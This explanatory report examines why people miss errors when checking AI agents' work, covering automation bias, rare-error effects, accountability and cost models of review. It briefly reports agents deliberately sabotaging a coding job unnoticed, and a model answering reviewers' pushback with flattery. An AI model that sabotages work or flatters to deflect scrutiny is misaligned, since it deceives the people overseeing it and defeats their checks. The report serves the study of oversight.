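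Plain-language explanations beside the assertions didn't improve accuracy overall. Poor explanations made people less accurate than good ones did, and more confident than no explanation did. Extra material about the work likewise made the web agent's reviewers more confident without making them better at judging it. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are old models. Newer models make fewer mistakes, though the remaining mistakes may be harder to see.

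All these errors were accidental or harmless. *Coding With "Enemy"* tested agents that deliberately sabotaged a long coding job, and nearly all the developers working with them did not notice the sabotage.

### Physicians given wrong advice

Physicians are a useful comparison because they know the subject and can often answer without help. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone. Then they saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that cites medical sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own.

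With CORA, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and 37 of the 46 improved. The benefit came from questions that CORA answered correctly. The published counts imply that its answer was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians had answered 48 of these correctly on their own but only 31 after seeing the wrong answer, so their accuracy on these questions fell from 52% to 34%.

Citations seem to have had a large effect on whether physicians kept a correct answer when CORA was wrong. There were 48 such decisions. Physicians who thought no source supported CORA kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions, while those who saw support in at least one source kept it in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and causation could also run the other way, because a physician who already finds an answer convincing may read its sources more generously. Chanda and colleagues tried to prevent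 this by reminding the physicians to judge the sources separately from the answer.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions had a larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

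| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop overstates how much accuracy the wrong suggestions took away, since the scores of around 80% include whatever help the right suggestions gave. But that doesn't easily explain the difference between the groups. With good suggestions, the least and the most experienced radiologists were almost equally accurate. A manager who saw only those results couldn't tell that one group was more than twice as good at resisting bad suggestions.

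Training doesn't reliably prevent reviewers from missing AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%.

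Those averages include three cases where the advice was fine. If the physicians did as well on those as the other group did, they scored only about 62% on the three with errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. It does show that trained physicians were still vulnerable to the AI's errors when using it was optional.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a similar trial with 72 physicians. One group also saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light, produced by three other AI models, for each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. Prompting people to look harder at particular cases can therefore recover some of the loss, if something can pick out the right cases.

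### People inspecting work without AI

People miss errors in each other's work too. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), Raymond Panko asked students to look for errors planted in a spreadsheet. They found 63% of the errors when working alone and 83% in groups of three. Judi See's *Visual Inspection* (2012), a literature review for Sandia National Laboratories, puts the typical inspection error rate for manufactured parts at 20% to 30%. A reviewer who misses a third of an AI agent's errors is therefore not unusual.

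Human checking of machine output sometimes works well. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Comparing a transcript with what somebody said is fairly simple, and reviewers have reason to stay alert when the raw transcript contains that many errors. Even so, the paper warns that omissions are hard to spot, because the reader has to notice something that isn't on the page.

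The spreadsheet students' 63% is well above the 45% for hidden bugs and the 49% for incorrect assertions, but AI may not explain the gap, because the material was different and the students were only looking for errors. Chanda and colleagues provide better evidence because the same physicians answered the same questions twice. The questions that CORA got wrong were already hard for physicians working alone, who missed nearly half of them. CORA's wrong answers then lowered their accuracy by another 18 percentage points. On those figures, most of the errors would have happened without AI, but its advice added a substantial number.

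The 13.6% for permission prompts is too low to be explained by ordinary human inaccuracy, since the commands were supposed to be clearly dangerous. But the testers were doing another job when the prompt appeared, and people clicked through software warnings long before AI agents existed. These experiments can't isolate the effect of AI, because none had the same people check the same errors both in work they believed came from a colleague and in work they believed came from an agent.

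### Why nobody can average these rates

For each experiment, the table gives the share of items that were wrong and the share of correct items that people rejected.

| Experiment | What people judged | Share that was wrong | Wrong items caught | Correct items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commands in permission prompts | One command per session | 14% | No figure |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, three summaries | A web agent's answers | Two in three | 39% to 65% | 0% to 17% |
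| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, old and new display | A web agent's answers | Half | 54% | 8% (old), 0% (new) |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code that passed its checks | Half | 45% | No figure |
| Kaufman and Murali | AI-written assertions | Half | 49% | 26% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Answers to medical questions | 13% | 34% | 10% |

The figures for physicians measure whether the final answer was right, so a physician who rejected CORA's wrong answer but then chose another wrong one counts as a miss.

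People were better at accepting correct work than at rejecting wrong work in every experiment that measured both. Their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had judged correctly. The people checking the web agent's answers were slightly more confident on average after missing an error than after finding one, with both the old display and the new.

An average of the catch rates would mostly reflect which experiments went into it. If every participant counted equally, about 85% of the weight would go to Anthropic's testers, who each saw one command and no finished work. Counting every experiment equally would be no better, because the researchers decided how hard the errors were to catch. Dissanayake and colleagues measured catch rates from 8% to 75% in the same group of people by changing the task.

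The share of wrong items matters as well. Someone who finds that half the items are wrong has good reason to suspect the next one, but an invoice agent may be wrong only once in twenty. Suppose the bookkeeper from earlier checked 1,000 invoices, 50 of them wrong, at the rates Kaufman and Murali measured. They would catch about 25 errors and reject 247 correct invoices, or about ten false alarms for every error caught. They would soon start accepting invoices they were unsure about, which would reduce the false alarms and probably the catch rate too.

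## Why checking becomes unsystematic

Checking is unsystematic when no rule decides which outputs a reviewer examines, or how closely. A bookkeeper checking an agent's entries might open every delivery note in October, only the odd-looking ones in December, and by March whichever ones there is time for. Several causes usually act together, but it helps to know which one matters most because the remedies differ. A bonus for careful work may change the habits of someone who skips checks to save time, but it won't help someone who no longer knows what a wrong entry looks like.

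### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even if each one is as visible as before. Psychologists study this low-prevalence effect with search tasks, in which someone looks for a target among other objects. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises work by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when the target appeared in 50% of trials, but 30% when it appeared in 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

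The effect cancels only part of the benefit of a better agent. At Wolfe's rates, people would miss 35 targets in 1,000 trials if 500 contained a target, and 3 if only 10 did. Making targets 50 times rarer would therefore make misses only about 12 times rarer. If invoices worked the same way, a more accurate agent would still lead to fewer wrong payments, but they would fall by less than the agent's error rate did.

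Researchers first explained the prevalence effect as a change in response bias, with people who rarely see a target becoming readier to answer "nothing there". Eye-tracking later showed that people often never look directly at a rare target, and that when they do, they are more likely to mistake it for something else. The newest explanation is that their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect in most of the analyses. Dewis and colleagues think rarity probably also has some direct effect, because several of their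 statistical comparisons were close.

Vigilance also declines, so people detect less as a long watch goes on. The classic experiments used brief signals, so an observer who looked away missed them for good. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that screening is different, because a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. An invoice also stays in view while someone checks it. But the permission prompts in Anthropic's experiment waited for an answer too, and the catch rate still fell over the session, so brief signals can't be the whole explanation.

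Slowing people down doesn't seem to help much. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing the effect, including forcing slower responses and having searchers work in pairs. Only mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and it also raised false alarms. A rule that reviewers must spend at least two minutes on every invoice may therefore achieve less than a manager would expect.

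### Reliable automation gets less attention

None of those searchers had an automated system to rely on, so the low-prevalence effect should occur even when office workers check an excellent colleague's work. Automation complacency is an additional problem, because it comes from what people believe about the machine.

The standard demonstration is a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh. People in a flight simulator steered and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines and sometimes missed a fault. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system caught far fewer of its failures than people with the variable one. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very well. An agent's user usually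 has other tasks, since people delegate a job to do something else meanwhile.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether better AI makes people try less. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, solely on the applicants' mathematical ability. The applications used data from an international skills test, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters had no AI. Others received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85%, or always, and they knew roughly how accurate it was. More accurate recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20.

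Recruiters with the 85% AI spent less time on each application than those with the 75% AI, and clicked on fewer sections of it. Dell'Acqua explains this with a simple model. Checking an applicant costs the recruiter some effort, $C$, measured in the same units as the value of one correct decision, and always reveals the truth. Let $p$ be the probability that the applicant is good, given the AI's rating. A recruiter who just follows the AI will be wrong with probability $\min(p, 1-p)$, so checking is worthwhile only if

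$$\min(p, 1-p) > C.$$

Suppose $C$ is 0.1. If the AI leaves a 25% chance of error, the recruiter checks and is always right. If a better AI leaves a 5% chance, the recruiter follows it without checking and is wrong 5% of the time. The better AI leads to worse decisions, even though the recruiter is better off after counting the effort saved.

The evidence that this happened to the recruiters' decisions is weak. Those with the better AI were less accurate, but the difference was statistically significant only on a scale that also accounted for their confidence. In a blog post, *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) estimates from the paper's results that recruiters chose correctly 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. The better AI was 85% accurate, so recruiters using it would have gained about ten points by following it every time. Unlike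 in the model, checking didn't reveal the truth, and the recruiters' own judgement made the results worse than the AI's alone.

Collins also notes that the instructions described the better AI more favorably, so the wording could have caused the difference. He doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the results on time and effort. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that people put less work into checking a better AI, but it does not reliably show that they would do better with a worse one.

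People's general attitude to AI also matters. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an experiment in which people classified images with guidance that was right only half the time. Some believed the guidance came from AI, and others believed it came from people. In the AI group, those with a positive attitude to AI performed worse than those with a less favourable one. The other group showed no such difference.

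Experienced Claude Code users show this kind of trust in their growing use of auto-approval. The trust becomes a problem when the agent's reliability changes without warning. A model update or a supplier's new invoice layout can suddenly raise the error rate, while the reviewer still checks only as closely as last quarter's results justified.

### The effort comes now and the cost comes later

Romeo and Conti's 2025 review of 35 studies, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, cites earlier research showing that people are more likely to trust automation too much when its work is hard to verify.

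*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments in which a total of 731 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Larger mazes took longer to check, but agreeing with the AI always took one click. When people saw only the AI's answer, they accepted more wrong answers on medium-sized mazes than on small ones.

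Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path drawn on the maze. If the answer was wrong, the path went through a wall. Seeing the path made no difference on the small and medium mazes, but people accepted fewer wrong answers on the largest, where checking whether the path crosses a wall is much quicker than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to follow helped more, and so did higher pay for correct answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that accepting wrong answers is partly a strategic choice about effort.

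This means an agent's explanation helps a reviewer only if checking it is quicker than redoing the work. Following a link to the right line of the delivery note may well be quicker, but reading a 7,000-word log probably isn't.

In the maze experiment, people were rewarded for being right, but at work someone else often has to deal with the error. The bookkeeper saves two minutes by not opening a delivery note, and in January a colleague spends an afternoon recovering a double payment. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), a survey, 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI shifting work to recipients, who had to verify claims or cut unnecessary text. One complained that colleagues send AI-generated documents with a note asking the reader to verify them, calling it "subcontracting the work to ME!" Because these complaints come from recipients, we can't infer from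 them how often senders skip the check, or why.

Effort also explains part of the low-prevalence effect. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards were unequal. But when reward favoured one target and frequency favoured another, frequency had the stronger influence, so some people miss rare errors even though they are trying hard to find them.

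### Polished work looks checked

Neat formatting and orderly reasoning used to take effort, so they were a rough sign that the author had been careful. A language model can produce both just as easily when the content is wrong, but readers still take them as a sign of care.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which people took a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. It also cites a study in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. The reviewers who accepted the web agent's wrong answers because its steps seemed logical made a similar mistake.

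This is different from trusting a machine. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments, with 1,223 people in total, in which a misleading AI-generated article influenced readers' reasoning whether they believed a person or an AI had written it. So hiding that an agent did the work would not remove this problem.

Questioning the agent may make things worse. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Harvard study in which professionals at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The more they pushed back, the more it used persuasion techniques such as flattery. A reviewer who asks the agent whether it is sure will usually get another well-written paragraph, which doesn't replace checking a source document such as the delivery note.

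Some readers now treat polish as a warning. In the co-worker survey, 76 respondents took stock AI formatting and phrasing as a sign that nobody had reviewed the work. These cues may make readers more careful, but they are a poor test of accuracy because a correct report can contain them too.

### Nobody wrote down what correct means

The bookkeeper never decided whether a price 2% above the purchase order counts as a match, so when the agent has already matched one, the entry looks reasonable. Next month a 4% difference looks reasonable too, because 2% was fine. After a year, the differences the agent accepts have become company policy without anyone choosing them.

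Checking is likely to become unsystematic for two reasons. First, long texts and code often have no single correct answer to compare them with, as Mitchell and colleagues point out. Second, people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own view, which psychologists call anchoring. A reviewer who has no standard and reads the agent's answer first will tend to use that answer as the standard.

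Most of the evidence for this is anecdotal. Some of the web agent's users accepted five recipes out of six as good enough, and the fruit fly laboratory first counted a run as a success because the result fell within tolerance. Neither case shows that anyone's standard changed over time. But a team can easily test for the problem by showing reviewers the errors they approved. "I didn't see that" suggests inattention, while "that's close enough" suggests that the team never agreed on a standard. Two reviewers who both noticed the 4% difference but disagreed about whether to accept it also lack an agreed standard.

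### Nobody notices when an error gets through

Reviewers who have a clear standard may still ignore it if nobody will ever ask about it. *When humans stop thinking*, a March 2026 paper by Le and Kunz, examines why service workers fail to validate AI-generated content. Axios reports that the main reason is that nobody pays attention to the errors, but the paper's findings are narrower.

Le and Kunz ran six experiments with 1,370 participants. In the first, people imagined working at a marketing agency and checked four AI-generated social media posts against a client's written details. Two posts were wrong: one said the shop was open around the clock, and the other promised free shipping on every order, though only orders over $50 qualified. Some participants read that they had to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. The others read that a basic check was enough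 and that no manager would look at their work.

People who felt less accountable reported more complacency. Each extra point of complacency was associated with about 75% higher odds of accepting the post with the wrong opening hours and about 60% higher odds of accepting the one about shipping. Complacency had no detectable association with accepting the two correct posts. The same pattern appeared among 160 retail workers who checked a summary of customer feedback.

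The analysis relies on self-reports, though, and appears to measure accountability by how accountable people said they felt, so it doesn't directly compare the two groups. People who feel less accountable may be less careful in general. After Le and Kunz controlled for complacency, accountability had no significant further effect on which posts people accepted. The participants were also imagining a job, so the results can't show how often real employers notice errors.

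None of these experiments tested rewards for volume. In the closest one, participants handled a refund request, and the link between low accountability and complacency was strongest when the procedure was complicated and they had several other urgent jobs. Employers often create these conditions. A company that counts invoices per day sees immediately that a careful bookkeeper processes fewer, but a missed duplicate invoice shows up months later in another department's figures, if at all.

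What people are accountable for also matters. Le and Kunz found that people accepted fewer errors out of complacency when they were accountable for the result than when they were accountable for following the process. They suggest that following every step can feel like diligence even if the answer is wrong. Signing a review form can feel like diligence in the same way.

Calling an AI system an employee may make responsibility even less clear. *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports BCG research in which human workers were more likely to blame AI "employees" for mistakes and did sloppier work themselves.

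### Reviewers lose practice

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". As a system takes over more of the work, its human operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on. The operator is then least prepared when the system fails and the operator has to step in.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that this applies to AI agents. People who delegate a job have fewer occasions to look for evidence and weigh alternatives, and developers become "cognitively distant" from code they are supposed to review. Newcomers may never learn the job well enough to check it. The paper also warns that, because models are trained partly on human feedback, later models could learn to repeat errors if reviewers approve wrong outputs and those approvals become training data. The paper bases its argument on other people's studies and reports no new experiment.

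A month-long study at the MIT Media Lab gives more direct evidence. According to MIT News, participants who relied on AI to verify facts got worse at detecting misinformation on their own. The skill that declined was a checking skill, although judging news stories is different from matching invoices.

Experience can help people resist wrong advice, as it did for the radiologists in the mammogram study. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, most of the weaker AI's advantage came from experienced recruiters, who were more willing to go against its advice. This willingness also made them less accurate than novices when the AI was perfect.

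A bookkeeper who hasn't matched an invoice by hand for a year may have forgotten which suppliers send their orders in several deliveries. If so, they can hardly tell whether an entry for ten boxes beside a delivery note for eight is a mistake or a partial delivery. Attention can return within minutes if someone has a reason to concentrate, but this knowledge takes much longer to rebuild.

### Telling the causes apart

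A team can look for the main cause by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether reviewers catch more errors.

| Change | Likely cause if reviewers then catch more errors |
|---|---|
| Make errors more common without announcing it | Errors were too rare |
| Describe the same work as coming from a less reliable source | Reviewers trusted the agent too much |
| Show the source document beside each entry | Checking took too much effort |
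| Remove the agent's explanation and formatting | Polish was persuading reviewers |
| Have reviewers write down the criteria before they see the output | Nobody had defined what was correct |
| Trace errors back to the approval, and relax the daily target | The organisation rewarded speed |
| Have reviewers do the job by hand for a few weeks | Reviewers had lost practice |

These tests don't fully separate the effects of rarity and trust, because if errors become more common, reviewers will eventually notice and trust the agent less. Mixing in a colleague's work with the same error rate would help. Rarity should make errors hard to find in both sets of work, while trust in automation should affect only how reviewers check the agent's.

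### Telling people to be careful

The easiest remedy, a warning that AI makes mistakes, would tell most people something they already know. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the US and found high awareness of AI errors. Many respondents also said they check the output, for example against other sources online, though people may overstate how much they check. Not knowing that AI makes mistakes therefore can't explain much of the unsystematic checking.

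Scientific American describes a Boston University study that tested more specific warnings. Researchers told students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then had them use it for related tasks. Students warned about summaries were significantly more likely to verify them, but the warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and few students checked those answers.

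Some students said they already trusted AI with mathematics, and some said the time limit left them less time to check. Effort may be another reason, because a student can compare a summary with its source but often has to solve a mathematical problem again to check the answer. The published account gives no rates or sample size, so we can't tell how large the benefit was. The study also measured whether students checked, which is easier to change than whether they found the errors.

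A warning can lower people's trust in AI without protecting them from a particular mistake. In the experiments with the misleading article, an advance warning reduced readers' general trust in AI-generated information but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. A plain disclaimer that AI-generated information may be misleading had no effect.

Lawyers have had stronger warnings than anyone in these experiments. Scientific American cites a database of more than 1,400 cases in three years in which courts dealt with AI errors. One Alabama attorney, after learning that he had cited a case that didn't exist, promised not to do it again and cited more nonexistent cases in the next sentence. But the database includes only people whose errors were discovered, so we can't tell from it how many other lawyers took the warnings seriously.

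### When skipping a check is reasonable

Skipping a check is sometimes sensible. If one invoice in 200 is wrong and the mistake takes five minutes to fix, checking all 200 for two minutes each takes 400 minutes and saves five. The calculation changes quickly when errors do more harm, as the next section shows.

People may also be right to defer to a system that is better than they are. In the dermatology experiment, CORA was right about 87% of the time, more often than the physicians who used it. Like the recruiters with the better AI, the physicians would have scored higher by accepting every answer. Deferring was therefore a good policy overall, even though they were poor at catching CORA's errors.

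A bookkeeper who skips checks for good reasons should skip them selectively. They would open the delivery note for a €40,000 invoice from a new supplier but approve the monthly stationery invoice without checking it. They would also check more if the documents were easier to open or if errors became more expensive. A bookkeeper who approves both invoices without checking is probably acting out of habit.

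It also helps to ask reviewers how often they think the agent is wrong. One who says one time in 1,000, when the true figure is one in 20, may be making a reasonable decision to skip checks based on bad information. Showing them the real error rate could be enough to change their behavior. Another may know the true figure and skip the check because a different department has to deal with the mistakes. More information won't change that, because skipping the check is reasonable for the reviewer even though it is bad for the company.

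However, a decision to save effort can't explain errors in work that people did examine. The programmers who judged AI-written assertions looked at every one and still recognised only half of the incorrect ones. Such a decision also doesn't easily explain why people abandon a judgement they have already made. Scientific American describes a simulation of drone warfare in which people classified images as civilians or enemy combatants, and a robot then gave them random feedback. Their first answers were mostly accurate, but they changed their minds in most cases where the robot disagreed. Deferring to the robot saved them no effort, because they had already classified the image.

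They may have assumed that the robot knew something they didn't, which would have been fair at first but is harder to defend once people can see that the advice is often wrong. In experiments at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, also described by Scientific American, participants received feedback on each answer and cash for correct ones. Each measure reduced deference to faulty AI without eliminating it.

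## What checking costs and when automation still pays

An agent is worth using if it saves more time than people spend checking its work and cleaning up after the errors they miss. The effects of missed errors are the hardest part to see, because another department often has to deal with them months later. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) expresses both checking and missed errors in minutes so that they can be added up.

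In Lijo's example, two analysts receive the same AI draft of a one-page brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. The careful analyst compares the draft with the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The hasty analyst likes the draft and sends it out after six minutes with both errors still in it. That saves 28 minutes at first, but if each error takes someone more than 14 minutes to sort out, the hasty review takes more time overall.

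### The break-even error cost

The calculation compares doing the job with the agent and doing it by hand on the average time per task, including instructions, checking and repairs, and on the share of finished outputs that are wrong. People make mistakes too, so only the extra errors count against the agent. Dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra escaped errors per task gives the break-even loss per error, which is how many minutes of work each extra error would have to waste to cancel out the time saved.

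Suppose an agent saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks. It breaks even when each extra error wastes 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes on average, so it saves time overall only if that average is below ten hours.

The table applies this to the bookkeeper's invoices. The times, the 1% error rate for invoices done by hand and the four hours needed to correct a wrong payment are assumptions. The agent gets 5% of invoices wrong, and the two checks catch 20% and 90% of those errors.

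| | By hand | Agent, quick check | Agent, careful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per invoice | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Wrong payments per 1,000 invoices | 10 | 40 | 5 |
| Later cost of errors, in minutes per invoice | 2.4 | 9.6 | 1.2 |
| Total minutes per invoice | 7.4 | 11.6 | 5.2 |

With the quick check, the agent saves three minutes per invoice but adds three errors per 100 invoices, so it breaks even if each error loses the company 100 minutes. A wrong payment loses 240 minutes, so the company would do better without the agent. The careful check takes twice as long, but with it, using the agent is both faster and more accurate than working by hand, so the agent is worth using however much time an error loses.

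Lijo also calculates the break-even error cost for a real experiment, in which Dell'Acqua and others gave management consultants a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% were right. They saved 11.5 minutes but gave about 25 more wrong answers per 100. The break-even error cost was therefore about 47 minutes, and few companies can find and undo bad strategic advice that quickly.

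Sometimes an AI tool makes work slower but better. In a trial with physicians that Lijo cites, GPT-4 added about two minutes per case and improved the physicians' reasoning scores. A tool like that is worth using only if errors are serious enough to justify the extra time.

### How long a check should take

Lijo also models how much checking is worth doing. The model has four quantities:

- $q$ is the agent's error rate.
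- $\kappa$ (kappa) is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there.
- $R$ is the number of minutes it takes to repair an error the reviewer has found.
- $c$ is the number of minutes an escaped error costs later, whoever pays them.

The first minute of checking finds an error with a probability of about $q/\kappa$, and finding it saves $c - R$ minutes. Checking is therefore worth starting only if $q(c-R)/\kappa$ is more than one minute, which means

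$$q > \frac{\kappa}{c - R}.$$

In Lijo's example, checking for an error takes 5 minutes, repairing one takes 10, and dealing with one that escapes takes 600. Checking is therefore worthwhile if the agent's error rate is above 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. People can stop checking a more reliable agent, but they first need a good estimate of its error rate.

Each further minute of checking is worth less than the last, because if there was an error, the reviewer has probably found it already. The chance of finding an error within $V$ minutes, if there is one, is $1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$. Checking stops being worthwhile after $\kappa \ln(q/q^{\dagger})$ minutes, when another minute would save less than a minute. Here $q^{\dagger}$ is the threshold just calculated. The table gives the results for four agents.

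| Agent's error rate | Best checking time per output | Errors caught | Outputs still wrong after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

The last column shows that as the agent's error rate falls from 20% to 2%, a sensible reviewer spends less time checking and lets through exactly as many errors as before. The finished work becomes more accurate only once the agent is so good that the reviewer stops checking altogether.

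A company that wants fewer errors to get past review should therefore make checking quicker. If showing the delivery note beside each entry halves the time needed to find an error, the threshold and the share of outputs that are still wrong both fall to 0.42%.

Checking also limits how fast the work can go. If a task takes $H$ minutes by hand, and a person spends $P$ minutes specifying it, $L$ waiting and $V$ checking, an agent can make the work at most $H/(P+L+V)$ times faster. If an invoice takes five minutes by hand and two minutes to check, even an instant and flawless agent can make the work at most 2.5 times faster. A buyer can't work out this limit from benchmarks that measure only an agent's accuracy.

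### The price of trusting an agent too much

Suppose the agent is wrong 20% of the time but its reviewer believes it is wrong only 2% of the time. The reviewer checks for 4.3 minutes instead of 15.8 and makes fewer repairs, which saves about 12 minutes per task. But the share of outputs that are still wrong rises from 0.85% to 8.5%. At 600 minutes lost per error, the 7.6 extra errors per 100 tasks add about 46 minutes per task. Subtracting the 12 minutes saved leaves a net loss of about 33 minutes per task from the reviewer's misplaced trust.

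A manager who timed the work would conclude that this reviewer was more efficient. Any of the causes of over-trust from the previous section could produce the same result while the time sheets still looked good.

Trusting the agent too little does much less harm than trusting it too much. In the same example, a reviewer who overestimates the agent's error rate tenfold wastes about seven minutes per task. Someone who has to guess the error rate is therefore better off guessing high.

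### Which of these results hold up

The exact figures depend on the strong assumptions that an output contains at most one error that matters, that repairs always work, and that there are no false alarms. They also depend on the reviewer committing to a checking time in advance, on enough time eventually revealing any error, and on reviewers weighing the full loss from an error, even if someone else bears it.

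Lijo tried relaxing several of these assumptions. The speed limit doesn't depend on how reviewers find errors, and neither does the finding that too much trust can make work faster and worse, but never slower or better. But the constant 0.85% changes if the reviewer stops at the first error, to 0.77% for an agent that is wrong 10% of the time and 0.60% for one that is wrong 30% of the time. If the chance of finding an error changes with time in a different way than assumed, the simple formula for checking time fails too.

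Two of the assumptions also fit human reviewers poorly. Programmers missed half of the incorrect assertions they examined, so people may never find some errors, however long they look. Because rare errors are easier to miss, $\kappa$ could also rise as the agent improves. If it does, a better agent could lead to more undetected errors in the range where checking is still worthwhile.

The model's least realistic assumption is probably that reviewers count costs that fall on others. This assumption makes the model a better guide to what a company should want from its reviewers than to what they will do.

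### AI reviewers told the wrong error rate

No experiment has tested the whole model on people. Lijo tested two of its predictions on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked AI drafts of short financial briefs. Each brief contained nine figures from three companies' quarterly reports, and some drafts had one planted error. The reviewer could look up the true figures one line at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each error it let through as 600 minutes, so checking all nine lines (27 minutes) saved time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts had an error.

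When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but it nearly always looked up either all nine lines or none. At a 2% error rate, it skipped checking in about three out of four reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in 54% of reviews, and at 10% and above it always did. The model had predicted a gradual increase.

Lijo then gave the reviewer a set of drafts, 30% of which were wrong. The reviewer let no errors through when it was told the true rate. When it was told the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Using the time values set in the instructions, giving the reviewer the false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to errors.

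All the damage came from the reviewer looking up fewer lines. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure. A warning to treat the 3% as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the figure unverified and then checked nothing.

In another part of the experiment, checking was a waste. Lijo had a cheaper model draft briefs and the reviewer, a stronger model, check them, and compared this with having the stronger model write the briefs alone. The reviewer checked every line of 20 drafts and corrected nothing, because the cheaper model had made no mistakes. The combination cost 2.2 times as much as the stronger model alone and took 3.2 times as long.

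These results come from one model that was following explicit prices, so they are weak evidence about human reviewers, who rarely know what an error costs. They are more relevant to companies that have one model check another, because an optimistic error rate in the checker's instructions may lead it to stop checking.

### OpenAI's review arithmetic

OpenAI's best models lose almost all of their speed advantage over experts when an expert has to review the result, according to *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses OpenAI's collection of assignments from 44 occupations, such as a legal brief or a sales forecast. OpenAI announced in 2025 that the models could complete these tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure doesn't include the time spent on review.

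An expert needs 404 minutes on average to do one of these tasks. GPT-5 needs about 4.5, which makes it 90 times faster. But reviewing a deliverable takes an expert 109 minutes, and graders preferred GPT-5's work to a human expert's only 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the task from scratch in the other 61% of cases, the speedup is

$$\frac{404}{4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404} \approx 1.12.$$

If the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, the speedup rises to 1.39. With the older GPT-4o, whose work won only 12.5% of the time, the one-attempt method takes longer than working without AI.

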